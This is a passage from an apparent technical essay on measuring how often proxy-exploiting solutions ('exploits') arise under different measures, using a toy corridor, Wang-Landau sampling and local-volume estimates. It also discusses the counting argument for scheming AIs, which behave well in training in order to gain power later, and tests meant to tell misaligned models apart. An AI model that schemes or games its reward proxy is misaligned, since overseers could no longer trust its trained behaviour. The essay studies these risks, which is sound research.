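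The fraction triples because random switching points cluster around an input of zero. Centring moves zero from the left end of the corridor to midway between cells 1 and 2, where turning back often creates an exploit. Readers therefore can't determine the result from the architecture, the weight scale and the spread of the bias terms unless they also know how the experimenter encoded the cells.

Larger networks may be less sensitive, in one respect, to the choice of weight distribution. In their experiment on Boolean functions, Valle Pérez and colleagues tried normal and uniform weight distributions with several variances and found very little effect on the curve of probability against rank. Because that curve shows how unequal the probabilities are but not which function has which probability, two weight distributions with the same curve could still give different exploit fractions.

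### What each measure is good for

Weighting every policy equally requires no assumptions about how an agent learns or stores its behaviour, so it suits comparisons between environments or proxies. It also matches a real procedure, since an agent that keeps a separate entry for each cell and fills in each one by coin toss will be an exploit 37.5% of the time. Its weakness, as the boat race showed, is that it counts the same behaviour once for every combination of choices in cells the agent never visits.

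Counting trajectories is more useful for listing the different ways of gaming a proxy and inspecting each one, but it requires deciding which trajectories are different. The corridor count treats bumping against the left end and shuttling between cells 0 and 1 as separate failures. Merging them would raise the exploit fraction from 2/5 to 2/4. The conditional exploit share would stay at 2/3 because it excludes failures, which is another reason to report it.

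Counting the policies that a network can produce describes the architecture without assuming a distribution over its weights. The count is most useful when it finds no exploits, since neither random draws nor training can then produce one, whatever the weight distribution. A share above zero is much less informative, because weights are usually far more likely to produce some policies than others.

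For questions about networks that someone will train, the natural choice is to count over random weights, ideally drawn from the distribution used to initialize training. The conditional exploit share then equals the rate at which guess and check reaches exploits, but whether gradient descent reaches them at a similar rate is an empirical question.

Programs are the right thing to count when the system searches through programs, or when the claim is about which behaviours have short descriptions. The result depends on the language and the length limit. For example, if the corridor's strings can also have three actions, with all three lengths equally likely, the exploit fraction falls from 12.5% to 8.3% and the conditional share from 25% to 17%. Every three-action string with at least two right moves reaches the goal within nine steps, and the others all fail.

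### The same choice in gene networks

Biologists face this choice when they model how genes switch each other on and off. In a Boolean network, each gene is on or off, and a rule computes its next state from the states of a few other genes. To find out what is special about real networks, researchers compare them with random ones. They often draw the random rules from a family called nested canalizing functions, which check their inputs one at a time. If the first input has a certain value, that value determines the output. Otherwise the rule checks the second input, and so on.

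The usual method draws a description of the rule at random: the order in which the inputs are checked, the value that settles the output at each check, and the resulting output. But neighbouring checks that lead to the same output can swap places without changing the rule, so some rules have many more descriptions than others. Ghosh and Kadelka (2026) calculated the effect in *Uniform sampling of canalizing Boolean functions reveals hidden biases*. They group consecutive checks that lead to the same output into layers. Rules with four inputs have four possible layer structures.

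| Checks in each layer | Share when every function has equal weight | Share when every description has equal weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/23 | 1/4 |
| 1, 3 | 4/23 | 1/4 |
| 2, 2 | 6/23 | 1/4 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 12/23 | 1/4 |

A random description is therefore 12 times as likely to give any particular rule from the top row as any particular rule from the bottom row.

The rules with fewer layers are also less sensitive. Average sensitivity is the average number of inputs that would each change the output if flipped alone. Drawing descriptions gives nested canalizing functions an average sensitivity of exactly 1, however many inputs they have. Drawing functions gives a figure that rises towards about 1.183 as the number of inputs grows. Ghosh and Kadelka conclude that the value of 1, which researchers had widely cited as a property of these functions, comes from the sampling method.

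They then built 10,000 random networks of 12 genes for each number of inputs per gene from two to six, and followed their behaviour exactly. Each network eventually settles into a fixed state or a repeating cycle. Networks built from random descriptions had fewer of these end states and shorter cycles than networks built from random functions, and were more orderly by two other measures. When Ghosh and Kadelka went back to 122 published models of real gene networks, the choice also affected how strongly the low-sensitivity rules stood out from chance. The rules stood out more against random functions than against random descriptions.

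This study did not count exploits, but its networks differed in the same way as the rows of the corridor table. Ghosh and Kadelka say that the older method of drawing descriptions may be appropriate if the description reflects the biological process under study, but that it does not sample functions uniformly. The same reasoning supports drawing weights when studying a process that starts from random weights.

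### The principle of indifference

The principle of indifference, which gives every solution equal weight when there is no reason to favour any of them, doesn't settle what to count over. In the corridor, weighting policies equally weights trajectories unequally, and the principle gives no basis for choosing which of the two to weight equally.

The best-known illustration is a puzzle that Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and someone draws a random chord, a straight line that joins two points on the circle. The puzzle is to find the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle. *Counting arguments in ai safety* goes through three answers.

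- Choose the two ends of the chord at random. If one end is at a corner of the triangle, the other must land on the third of the circle between the two opposite corners, so the probability is 1/3.
- Choose a random radius and a random point along it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is long enough if the point is in the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2.
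- Choose a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint. The midpoint must fall in an inner circle with half the radius and a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Each procedure would produce its own answer if someone ran it many times. The puzzle arises only because "a random chord" doesn't specify a procedure.

Philosophers have looked for a rule that would pick one answer. One candidate is the maximum entropy principle, which selects the most spread-out distribution consistent with what is known. Shackel and Rowbottom (2020) argue in *Bertrand's paradox and the maximum entropy principle* that it does no better on this puzzle. In a later book, *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel proposes limiting the cases to which the principle of indifference applies.

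None of this invalidates a measured exploit fraction. Norton points out in *Problems for Probability* that we know the probabilities for dice because we make them perfect cubes and roll them vigorously, a physical process that makes the outcomes equally likely. In a sampling experiment, a line of code makes them equally likely. The problem arises when someone uses a fraction measured under one process as a probability for another, such as training.

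### Counting the possible goals of an AI

What to count over is the central dispute about a well-known argument about scheming. A schemer, in this literature, is an AI system that behaves well during training as a strategy for gaining power later. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith sets out the argument in his report *Scheming AIs*. Suppose training rewards a system for collecting gold coins. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well, such as wanting gold coins, something closely tied to them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, since any of these could give it a reason to do well in training first. More possible schemers than non-schemers would then get a high reward, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

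This amounts to claiming that the conditional exploit share is high, if the true return includes what the system does after training. The count is over goals, and Carlsmith notes in a footnote that the space of goals seems infinite and so needs a measure.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't rely on it, because it assumes that training is equally likely to select any of the high-scoring systems. He gives the example of predicting where Bob will eat. There may be ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if Bob prefers Mexican food, he might go to a Mexican one. Even an enormous ratio might not matter much. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemers for every non-schemer, and each step of training could halve the options, 100 extra steps could offset that ratio, which is very few in a large training run. He gives more weight to his "hazy" version of the argument. There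 seem to be lots of ways to end up with a schemer, so without a strong reason to think that training avoids them, the possibility of getting one deserves substantial weight.

The 2¹⁰⁰ example shows only that training could overcome a huge ratio. The count includes only schemers and non-schemers that score well, so training can favour the non-schemers only if scheming has some disadvantage. Carlsmith thinks it may, because a schemer has to do extra reasoning. In the corridor, training pressure favours the exploits instead, because every exploit has a proxy return of 6 and the direct route to the goal earns only 4.

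### Belrose and Pope's objection

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* argues against both versions. Its main example is the parody about addition tables, in which the same reasoning predicts that networks will almost never generalise. Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference. They point out that a die can come to rest at infinitely many angles, and that giving each angle equal weight would predict that dice often balance on a corner. One can also give any event a probability of 50% by listing only two outcomes, that it happens and that it doesn't.

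Belrose and Pope also consider a repair by the philosopher Michael Huemer, who would apply the principle of indifference only to the variables that explain the others. This would allow a count over goals if an AI system stored its goal in one place and its behaviour followed from that goal. Belrose and Pope doubt that trained networks will work that way. They see a goal as a summary of how a system behaves, so behaviour is more basic than the goal and there is no separate list of goals to count.

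The parody does refute giving every function equal weight, which is badly wrong for networks whose randomly drawn parameters produce some functions many orders of magnitude more often than others. But it leaves open a count that weights functions correctly. Removing an argument for scheming also doesn't show that scheming is improbable. Belrose and Pope put the chance of it arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, and to support a figure that low, they need evidence about what training favours. Some of the evidence they briefly mention is itself a claim about how to weight the solutions. They say networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, which would make a sudden switch from good behaviour to bad less likely.

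### Would counting programs or weights rescue the argument?

According to several replies to the essay, Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who has argued that scheming is likely, wrote in the comments that a sound count is taken over parameters or algorithms. Carlsmith explains that Hubinger measures an algorithm's simplicity by the length of the code needed to write it down.

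As an invented example of how this changes the result, suppose every program is 100 bits long. A general rule for addition takes 20 bits and the computer ignores the other 80, so 2⁸⁰ programs contain the rule. A program that memorises the training examples needs 60 bits to store them, and the other 40 determine its answers to new sums, so there are 2⁴⁰ such programs. If each memorising program computes a different function, counting functions favours memorising by 2⁴⁰ to 1, while counting programs favours the general rule by the same ratio. The parody therefore fails when we count programs, and its failure is no longer evidence against counting.

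Steven Byrnes, another commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argues that the case for schemers still holds after the change. He reasons that a program that leaves its goal unspecified is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness, and that whatever fills the spare bits becomes the goal, which makes the counting argument and the simplicity argument equivalent.

We can turn this into a comparison of two numbers. Let g be the number of bits needed to specify the intended goal, and s the number of extra bits of machinery that a schemer needs in order to plan and deceive. If almost any filling of the spare bits gives a goal that leads to scheming, schemers outnumber non-schemers by

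2^(g − s) to 1.

The count favours schemers if g is larger than s, and non-schemers if s is larger. Byrnes accepts that deception takes extra machinery, but says anyone discussing very powerful AI has already assumed the system can plan and deceive, which would make s small. Someone who thinks ordinary training data make the intended goal easy to specify would say g is small. Nobody has measured either number in a real network.

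The formula also assumes that training searches over programs of varying length. A neural network has a fixed size and does about the same amount of computation for every input, so counting weight settings would describe training more accurately. Hubinger said in the same discussion that he would be happy to count weight settings, but we don't understand the space of them well enough. Belrose also accepted a version that uses the distribution of initial weights, though she wouldn't call it a counting argument because it doesn't rely on indifference.

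Carlsmith notes that the number of possible weight settings on a real machine is finite, so they could be counted literally. The corridor shows that such a count is still one choice of measure among others. Suppose w and b are each equally likely to be any ordinary 32-bit floating-point number, a standard format for storing weights. About half of these numbers lie between −1 and 1, and the rest extend to about ±3 × 10³⁸. One weight is therefore usually much larger in magnitude than the other, and the switching point rarely falls between 1 and 3. The exploit fraction is about 0.16%, compared with 7.4% for normally distributed weights, and the difference comes only from how engineers designed the number format.

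### Do all reasonable measures agree?

A commenter on *Counting arguments in ai safety* offers a different defence, arguing that we may not know the right measure, but friendly goals are a tiny share under almost any measure unless someone builds very specific information into it. The post's author replies that this is a counting argument about counting arguments. He supposes that, of all possible sets of DNA that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, a vanishingly small fraction would produce legs, yet evolution had no great difficulty producing clever animals with legs. He concedes that counting gives some evidence, but less the further the count is from how the systems are actually trained.

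The choice of measure would matter much less if all reasonable measures agreed. Two changes to the corridor test whether they do, on a small scale. The first lengthens it to ten cells, as before. The second keeps four cells but reverses the controls in cell 2, so that "left" moves the agent right and "right" moves it left. The table gives the conditional exploit share under three measures.

| Measure | Original corridor | Ten cells | Controls reversed in cell 2 |
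|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per policy | 75% | 99.5% | 75% |
| Random weights, inputs not centred | 15% | 16% | 100% |
| Repeating strings of one or two actions | 25% | 25% | 75% |

Lengthening the corridor makes intended solutions extremely rare among policies, but hardly changes their share among programs or parameter settings. "Always go right" is just as easy to write down for a ten-cell corridor as for a shorter one, and almost as easy to get from random weights. So some reasonable measures don't make the intended behaviour rare here.

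Reversing the controls has the opposite effect. To reach the goal, the agent must now choose right, left and right in cells 1, 2 and 3. The threshold unit can change direction only once, so it can't do this, and every unit that meets the proxy threshold is an exploit. Among the strings, the exploits and intended solutions swap places, with "right" and "right, right" now shuttling between cells 1 and 2 and "right, left" reaching the goal. Giving each policy equal weight still yields 75%, because the weight doesn't depend on how complicated the policy is.

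Measures that favour simple behaviour are therefore reassuring only when the intended behaviour is simple by the same standard. A similar question is at the centre of the disagreement about AI goals. Belrose and Pope expect training to favour the behaviour people want, while their critics expect it to favour something else that scores just as well. Counting possible goals can't settle this unless the measure reflects how likely training is to produce each one.

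Experiments on trained systems are more informative. Another comment on Belrose and Pope's essay cites a 2023 study in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Placing the coin randomly in just a couple of percent of training episodes fixed this. A vast number of strange policies would have fitted either set of training episodes, so if every function had equal weight, training would probably have produced one of them. Instead, the agent learned a simple wrong rule, and learned the right one once the training data ruled out the first.

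## Estimating fractions too small to find by random sampling

If one weight setting in 10²⁰ is an exploit, random sampling needs about 10²⁰ draws to find the first one. If a smaller sample of n draws finds none, it gives only an upper limit on the fraction, about 3/n at 95% confidence. Listing every setting is practical only for the very smallest networks.

For small networks, the Wang-Landau algorithm can estimate very small fractions with a random walk that spends as much time among rare solutions as among common ones. For networks with millions of weights, a faster method starts from a trained network and measures how far its weights can move before its behaviour changes. This gives the size of the region around that one network, not the fraction of solutions that are exploits.

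### The Wang-Landau algorithm

Wang and Landau developed the method in *An efficient, multiple range random walk algorithm* (2001) to count how many states of a model magnet have each energy. Mele, Menichetti and colleagues used it in *Density of states in neural networks* (2024) to count binary networks by their number of training mistakes. Pakman and colleagues counted jointly over training accuracy and test accuracy. To count exploits, the experimenter replaces these two accuracies with the proxy return and the true return, which gives the joint density of states.

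The experimenter first divides the possible pairs of returns into squares. Each square has a visit count, starting at 0, and an estimate g, starting at 1, of how many weight settings it contains. An update factor f starts at e, about 2.718. The walk begins at any weight setting and repeats these steps.

1. Propose a change of weights. Flip the signs of a few randomly chosen weights, run the new network, and record its proxy return p′ and true return t′.
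2. Accept or reject the change. If the current returns are p and t, accept with probability

   min(1, g(p, t) / g(p′, t′)).

The walk always accepts a move to a square with a lower estimate, and accepts a move to a square with an estimate 100 times higher once in 100 tries.
3. Update the estimate by multiplying g by f in the walk's current square, and add 1 to that square's visit count. Do this even after a rejected move.
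4. Check from time to time whether the histogram of visits is flat. Wang and Landau called it flat if every square had at least 80% of the average number of visits.
5. When the histogram is flat, replace the update factor f with its square root, reset the visit counts to zero and continue. Wang and Landau stopped when f was about 1.00000001.

Early on, each visit makes a square harder to re-enter, which pushes the walk into squares it hasn't visited. Later, if the estimate for a square is too low, the walk goes there too often, and each visit raises the estimate, correcting the error. Once all the estimates are right, the chance of being at a particular setting is proportional to 1/g, where g is the number of settings in its square, so every square gets the same share of visits.

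The ten-cell corridor shows the effect. Each policy is a set of ten left-or-right choices, which can replace binary weights, and each step of the walk changes one of them.

| What the agent does | Proxy return | True return | Policies | Share of random draws | Share of visits in a finished walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reaches cell 2 | 0 | 0 | 512 | 50% | 25% |
| Loops through cell 2 | 6 | 0 | 384 | 37.5% | 25% |
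| Passes cell 2 once, then loops further on | 1 | 0 | 126 | 12.3% | 25% |
| Reaches the goal | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.2% | 25% |

A random draw finds the two policies that reach the goal only once in 512 tries, but the walk spends a quarter of its time on them because it rarely leaves them. For example, changing the choice in one of cells 4 to 9 would lead to the square with 126 policies, and the walk accepts that move with probability 2/126. It stays at the goal policies for about 90 steps on average. Those steps are far from independent, so a Wang-Landau run needs many round trips between squares before its estimates are reliable.

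### From the table to an exploit fraction

The walk gives only the relative sizes of the squares. If it covers the whole range of both returns, the experimenter can rescale the estimates to add up to 2^N for a network with N binary weights, as Mele and colleagues did. The exploit fraction is then the total size of the squares that meet the proxy threshold but miss the true one, divided by 2^N. The same estimates give the fraction for any other pair of thresholds that fall on the edges of squares.

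Covering the whole range can take too long. Pakman and colleagues restricted their walks to networks with at most five training mistakes and test accuracy within a band ten percentage points wide that included the most common value. A table restricted this way can't give the exploit fraction, because its total is unknown. It can give the conditional exploit share, because the unknown factor cancels when one divides the number of exploits by the number of networks that meet the proxy threshold, but the band has to contain practically all of those networks. If intended solutions are rare and have much higher true returns than the rest, a band around the most common value will miss them.

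Even the restricted runs took a lot of computation, because each proposed network had to go through the full training and test sets. Each walk tested about 1.5 million proposals an hour on its own graphics processor. With 300 or 600 training examples, the runs took between 274 and 645 hours, or 11 to 27 days. It makes sense to try plain sampling first, because good networks are not always rare. Mele and colleagues found that when two classes of data points lie far apart in opposite directions, most settings of a simple binary network label nearly all the points correctly or nearly all of them wrongly.

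### Replica exchange

Several walks can divide the sampling, each confined to a limited range of scores called a window. But a window can trap a walk. Suppose a window contains only networks with high proxy returns, and every path from an exploit to an intended solution passes through networks with low proxy returns. A walk that starts among the exploits will never reach an intended solution. It can still visit every square within its reach equally often and pass the flatness test, so the experimenter would report a conditional exploit share of 100%, whatever the true figure.

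Vogel, Li and colleagues (2013), in *A generic, hierarchical framework for massively parallel Wang-Landau sampling*, reduce this risk with replica exchange. They make neighbouring windows overlap, by about 75% in their examples, and regularly propose that two walks swap the configurations they hold. If walk i holds network X, walk j holds network Y, and both networks fit in both windows, the swap goes ahead with probability

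min(1, [gᵢ(X) × gⱼ(Y)] / [gᵢ(Y) × gⱼ(X)])

where gᵢ(X) is walk i's current estimate for the square that contains X. An exploit can then pass down through the windows, change while its score is low, and come back up as an intended solution. In a model of a protein with 67 units, a single walk failed to converge in a year of processor time, while every parallel run finished within a month.

At the end, the experimenter joins the windows by adding a constant to each window's log g. Pakman and colleagues chose the constants that made the windows agree as closely as possible where they overlap.

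Swaps help only if some window reaches scores low enough for walks to move between the two kinds of solution. In Pakman and colleagues' experiments, no walk could visit a network with more than five training mistakes, so none could take a long detour through bad networks. Nothing suggests that this distorted their results, but someone counting exploits should start several runs from known exploits and several from known intended solutions. If the two sets of runs give different estimates, the walks are probably trapped.

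### Checking the estimate against full enumeration

A Wang-Landau program should first run on a network small enough to enumerate. With twenty binary weights, for example, the experimenter can list every setting and compare the exact table with the estimated one, cell by cell.

Missing squares are the first thing to look for. Some pairs of returns are impossible (no policy in the corridor has a proxy return of 2), so the flatness test has to leave them out. But the program can't distinguish an impossible square from one the walk hasn't found yet. A run can therefore end without finding a square that contains only a few exploits.

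The comparison should use the counts as well as their logarithms. Wang and Landau checked their method against exact results for a magnet on a 32-by-32 lattice and found an average error of 0.035% in log g, the logarithm of the count. On that lattice, log g reaches about 700, where a 0.035% error is about 0.25, which changes the count by 28%. An error of that size would hardly matter for a fraction of one in 10²⁰⁰, but it could shift a conditional exploit share near 50% by several percentage points.

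Running the program for longer won't necessarily remove the error. In *Fast algorithm to calculate density of states*, Belardinelli and Pereyra compared the standard method with exact counts on an 8-by-8 lattice. The error stopped shrinking after a while, because the update factor falls too fast for later visits to correct earlier mistakes. They fix this by tracking t, the number of proposals divided by the number of squares. Once the usual halving would take log f below 1/t, the program keeps log f equal to 1/t from then on. The error then keeps falling in proportion to 1/√t, so four times as many proposals halve it.

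Symmetry provides another check, which also works on networks too large to enumerate. In a binary network with a single layer, a yes-or-no output and no bias term, reversing the sign of every weight reverses every answer. The number of weight settings with 3 mistakes out of 100 must therefore equal the number with 97, so any difference between the two estimates is estimation error.

Real-valued weights require a different way of proposing changes. If the weights come from a standard normal distribution, one can replace each weight w with √(1 − s²) × w + s × z, where s is a small step size and z is a new draw from the same distribution. This leaves the distribution unchanged, and the final estimates should add up to 1 instead of 2^N. The corridor's threshold unit is a convenient test because the walk should give 50.0% failures, 7.4% exploits and 42.6% intended solutions.

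Continuous returns are harder, because a fine grid over two returns has very many squares. *Wang-Landau algorithm for continuous models and joint density of states* proposes spreading each update smoothly over nearby scores. *Monte Carlo simulation of joint density of states in one-dimensional Lebwohl-Lasher model* (2008) reports that this approach gave discouraging results and that a two-dimensional walk took a lot of computation even for a moderately sized system. An environment with whole-number returns avoids this problem.

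### Measuring the region around a trained network

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) answers a narrower question, but for much larger networks. It starts from a trained network, called the anchor, and estimates the probability that randomly drawn weights would land in the region around it where networks behave almost identically to the anchor. The paper calls this probability the local volume.

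They compare behaviour using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They average it over a sample of inputs and usually set the cutoff at 0.01 nats, a small difference. A weight setting belongs to the region only if the divergence stays below the cutoff at every point on the straight line from the anchor to that setting.

1. Choose a random direction in weight space.
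2. Move the weights away from the anchor in that direction, and find by repeated halving the distance r at which the divergence reaches the cutoff.
3. Raise r to the power n, where n is the number of weights, because volume in n dimensions grows as the nth power of distance.
4. Repeat for k directions, average the results, and multiply by the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1.

This gives an ordinary volume, which can be infinite. In a set of handwritten digits, for example, some pixels are never used, so changing the weights attached to them has no effect, however large the change. Scherlis and Belrose therefore replace the third step with an integral along the ray, weighted by the distribution that initialized the network, which gives a probability instead. Because the normal distributions they use give very large weights almost no probability, the integral is finite even along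 an infinitely long ray.

### Why the simple estimate is far too low

The average over directions is unbiased, but Scherlis and Belrose say it will very probably be too small by millions of orders of magnitude. To see how both can be true, suppose a network has 1,000 weights and its region is an ellipsoid that extends 1 from its center along 500 axes and 10 along the other 500. Its volume is 10⁵⁰⁰ times that of a ball of radius 1.

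A random direction is a mixture of all 1,000 axes, and the short ones cut the ray off at about 1.4. Raising 1.4 to the power 1,000 gives roughly 10¹⁴⁸, about 350 orders of magnitude too small. Even the best of 100 directions would typically give only about 10¹⁷³. With enough samples the average would be correct, because some directions point almost entirely along the long axes and give values around 10⁸⁵². These turn up about once in 10³⁵² draws, so no practical number of extra samples would include one.

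A large overestimate is extremely unlikely. By Markov's inequality, an estimate that is never negative and is correct on average has at most a 1 in 10^m chance of being at least 10^m times the true value. In practice, the estimate is therefore a lower bound, and a larger estimate is nearly always more accurate.

Preconditioning raises the estimate by stretching the random directions towards those in which the region extends furthest. It then divides by a correction factor to keep the average unbiased. In the ellipsoid, multiplying the components along the long axes by √10 and dividing those along the short axes by √10 would give exactly 10⁵⁰⁰ on every draw.

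In a real network, nobody knows the region's axes in advance. Scherlis and Belrose estimate them using Adam, a popular training algorithm that keeps a running average of the squared slope of the loss for each weight. Weights with small slopes can probably move a long way without changing the network's behaviour. On a network with 4,810 weights, this gave much larger estimates than the simple method. Using the full matrix of curvatures, which should in theory describe the region better, hardly helped, and they could not explain why. *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks* (2026) also warns that uniformly drawn directions can miss most of the relevant settings, and uses sequential Monte Carlo, which moves a group of samples towards the low-loss directions in stages.

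A preconditioned estimate is usually still a lower bound, because real regions are not perfect ellipsoids and the slopes are only a rough guide to their shape. Scherlis and Belrose say they don't know how close their figures are to the true values. *From Global to Local* (2025) provides a benchmark for a related quantity, the rate at which a region's volume shrinks as the cutoff tightens, but that rate does not determine the volume.

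### What the Pythia figure means

Scherlis and Belrose applied the method to Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. They estimate that a random draw from the distribution that initialized it would land in the region around the trained model about once in

10^(3.6 × 10⁸)

tries, a number with 360 million zeros. They measured the divergence on 20 passages of text, so "behaves almost identically" means on those passages. The cutoff matters too. The volume changed roughly as the cutoff raised to the power n/2, so a cutoff ten times stricter would add about 15 million zeros.

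The figure is not the probability that training produces such a model, since training doesn't draw weights at random. It is also not the chance of drawing a language model as good as Pythia 31M, because many networks with different output probabilities or very different weights could predict text equally well. Finally, we can't use it to judge whether desirable models are rarer than undesirable ones, because any particular trained network of this size would probably have an astronomically small local volume.

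Dividing the 360 million zeros among the weights gives nearly 12 per weight, or about 39 bits. If a file stored each weight in 32 bits, tossing a coin for every bit would reproduce the exact model more often, about once in 10^(3.0 × 10⁸) tries. The two figures are compatible because coin tosses and initialization have different probability distributions. We can't determine from the figure alone whether training moved many weights to values that initialization rarely produces or the estimate is much too low.

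### One region or all the exploits

The exploit fraction is the total volume of all exploits anywhere in weight space. A local volume covers only the weight settings that can be reached from one anchor along a straight line without the behavior changing. The corridor's threshold unit is small enough to calculate both exactly. For an anchor that shuttles between cells 1 and 2, the local volume is 5.1% if "the same behavior" means following the same path. The total for all exploits is 7.4%, because it also includes units that shuttle between cells 2 and 3.

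The gap is much wider in larger networks. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves the function unchanged. A layer of 40 neurons has about 8 × 10⁴⁷ orderings, and every straight line from the anchor to another ordering may pass through networks that behave differently. These copies multiply the volumes of an exploit and an intended solution by about the same factor if both use the same architecture. However, the number of different exploits need not match the number of different intended solutions. If each exploit region has a volume of 10⁻²⁰ and each intended region has a volume of 10⁻¹⁸, then 100,000 exploit regions take up 100 times as much space in total as 10 intended regions, although each intended region is 100 times larger.

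Adding up local volumes would give the total only if every region had an anchor and overlaps were counted only once. Repeated training runs provide anchors only in the regions that training reaches, and those regions may not contain most of the exploits.

### How the estimator can create a false difference

Suppose an experimenter trains one exploit and one intended solution, each with 1,000 weights, and wants to know which has the larger local volume. The exploit's region is the ellipsoid described above, and the intended solution's region is a ball of radius √10. Both have a volume of 10⁵⁰⁰. The simple method measures the ball exactly because every ray has the same length. For the ellipsoid, it gives only about 10¹⁷¹ with 100 directions, because the longest sampled ray contributes nearly all of the average. The intended solution therefore appears to be more than 10³⁰⁰ times as common as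 the exploit, although the regions differ only in shape.

Preconditioning can introduce the same error if it suits one network better than the other. Scherlis and Belrose know this and always report the simple estimate as well. Agreement between the two estimates is reassuring but doesn't rule out a shared bias, because both methods tend to underestimate the volume of elongated regions. Comparing two lower bounds doesn't show which true volume is larger. A useful test is to run the estimator on artificial regions of known volume and various shapes, with as many dimensions as the network has weights. A test in two or three dimensions would miss the problem, which grows with the number of weights.

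Scherlis and Belrose compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights, one of which they had "poisoned" by training it to do badly on a separate set of images. The poisoned network had the smaller estimated volume at the end of training, with or without preconditioning. But it had the larger one for much of the run, and the order switched only after about 30,000 steps, so the comparison also depends on when in training it is made.

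Later tests by EleutherAI, the research group behind the method, were less encouraging. EleutherAI tried to use local volume to distinguish ordinary language models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned. It expected the misaligned models to have smaller volumes, but altering their weights changed their behaviour slightly less on average, and the measure separated the two kinds of model poorly. In separate experiments on small networks, EleutherAI found that architectures with similar local volumes could learn differently, and that greater depth and larger weights did not reduce the volume as expected.

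## Comparing the fraction with what training finds

The conditional exploit share, whether found by listing, sampling or a Wang-Landau walk, is the rate at which guess and check ends in an exploit. Other kinds of training may end in exploits at a higher or lower rate, which an experimenter can find only by training many times and counting the runs that end in one.

### Measuring the reach rate

1. Draw the starting points from the same distribution as the count.
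2. Train from each start on the proxy reward alone. Keep the algorithm, its settings and the number of steps the same in every run.
3. Test each final solution on fresh episodes and classify it as an exploit, an intended solution or a failure, using the thresholds from the count.
4. Divide the number of exploits by the number of runs to get the reach rate. Then work out the share of exploits among the runs that met the proxy threshold, which is the figure to set beside the conditional exploit share. If 100 runs give 30 exploits, 10 intended solutions and 60 failures, the reach rate is 30%, but 75% of the successful runs are exploits.
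5. Repeat the comparison at the proxy score that the runs actually reached. If most runs end far above the threshold, the relevant conditional share is the one among solutions that score equally well.

The number of runs limits the precision. If 150 of 200 successful runs end in exploits, the 95% interval for the exploit share is about 69% to 81%. Recording each run's starting point also helps, because some starting points are already exploits.

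### Hill climbing in the corridor

The four-cell corridor has only 16 deterministic policies, so we can start a search from every one. A simple local search tries changing the action in each cell separately at each step and makes the change that gives the highest proxy return. It stops when no change strictly improves that return.

Under the original rewards, looping through cell 2 earns 6 and reaching the goal earns 4. Eight of the 16 starting policies go left in cell 1 and earn nothing, so the search first changes that action to right. Six of the eight then loop. The other two go right in cells 2 and 3 and reach the goal, but turning back in either of those cells raises the return from 4 to 6, so the search makes that change too. It does the same to the two policies that start as intended solutions. All 16 starting policies end as exploits, although only 6 of the 16 possible policies are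 exploits.

If the designer raises the bonus for reaching the goal from 3 to 6 and keeps the proxy threshold at 4, reaching the goal earns 7 and looping still earns 6, so the same six policies are exploits. But only 4 of the 16 starts end in an exploit. Those four go left in both cell 2 and cell 3. They end up shuttling between cells 1 and 2, and reaching the goal from there would take two changes. Either change alone leaves the return at 6, so the search stops.

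A bonus of 5 makes the two kinds of behaviour tie.

| Goal bonus | Return for reaching the goal | Return for looping | Exploit fraction | Conditional exploit share | Starts that end in an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 6/16 | 75% | 16 of 16 (100%) |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 6/16 | 75% | 12 of 16 (75%) |
| 6 | 7 | 6 | 6/16 | 75% | 4 of 16 (25%) |

The conditional exploit share predicts the reach rate exactly in the middle row. The two behaviours score the same there, so changing cells 2 and 3 doesn't raise the score, and the search leaves them at their starting values. In the other rows, the search moves toward whichever behaviour scores higher. The share can't reflect this because it counts everything above the threshold equally.

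The comparison at the same score does better. With a bonus of 3, every run ends at a proxy return of 6, where all the policies are exploits. With a bonus of 6, twelve runs end at 7, where no policies are exploits, and four end at 6, where all are. The match is trivial because each score in those two rows belongs to only one kind of solution. In an environment where exploits and intended solutions share the same scores, the comparison would separate training's tendency to reach higher scores from any tendency to find some solutions more often than others with the same score.

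The reach rate also depends on the search rule. If the search accepts changes that leave the return the same, as well as improvements, and runs for long enough, it can drift away from the loop between cells 1 and 2. With the bonus at 6, all 16 starts then reach the goal and the reach rate falls from 25% to zero, with no change to the corridor or the rewards. The reach rate depends on how many starting points lead to an exploit (its basin of attraction), which is a different quantity from the number of exploits. Under the strict rule, the search finds the goal when it starts from four of the six exploits.

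### Guess and check against gradient descent

For neural networks, the closest work to this comparison is research on why trained networks do well on new data. The proxy in this case is accuracy on the training examples, and the true objective is accuracy on new ones. The volume hypothesis is that good solutions fill most of the space of weight settings that fit the training data, so nearly any method that fits the data should find one. The alternative is that gradient descent is itself biased towards good solutions.

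Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested this in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* by training networks without gradients. In one method, guess and check, they drew weights uniformly at random until the network classified every training example correctly. With few training examples, the resulting networks did about as well on new data as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on a few examples at a time. This result supports the volume hypothesis.

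In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) traced the agreement to a poor choice of starting weights for SGD. Their main test used 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, and they used each method to collect 2,000 networks that classified all 16 correctly.

| Starting weights for SGD | Test accuracy, guess and check | Test accuracy, SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between −1 and 1, as in Chiang and colleagues | 82.8% | 83.6% |
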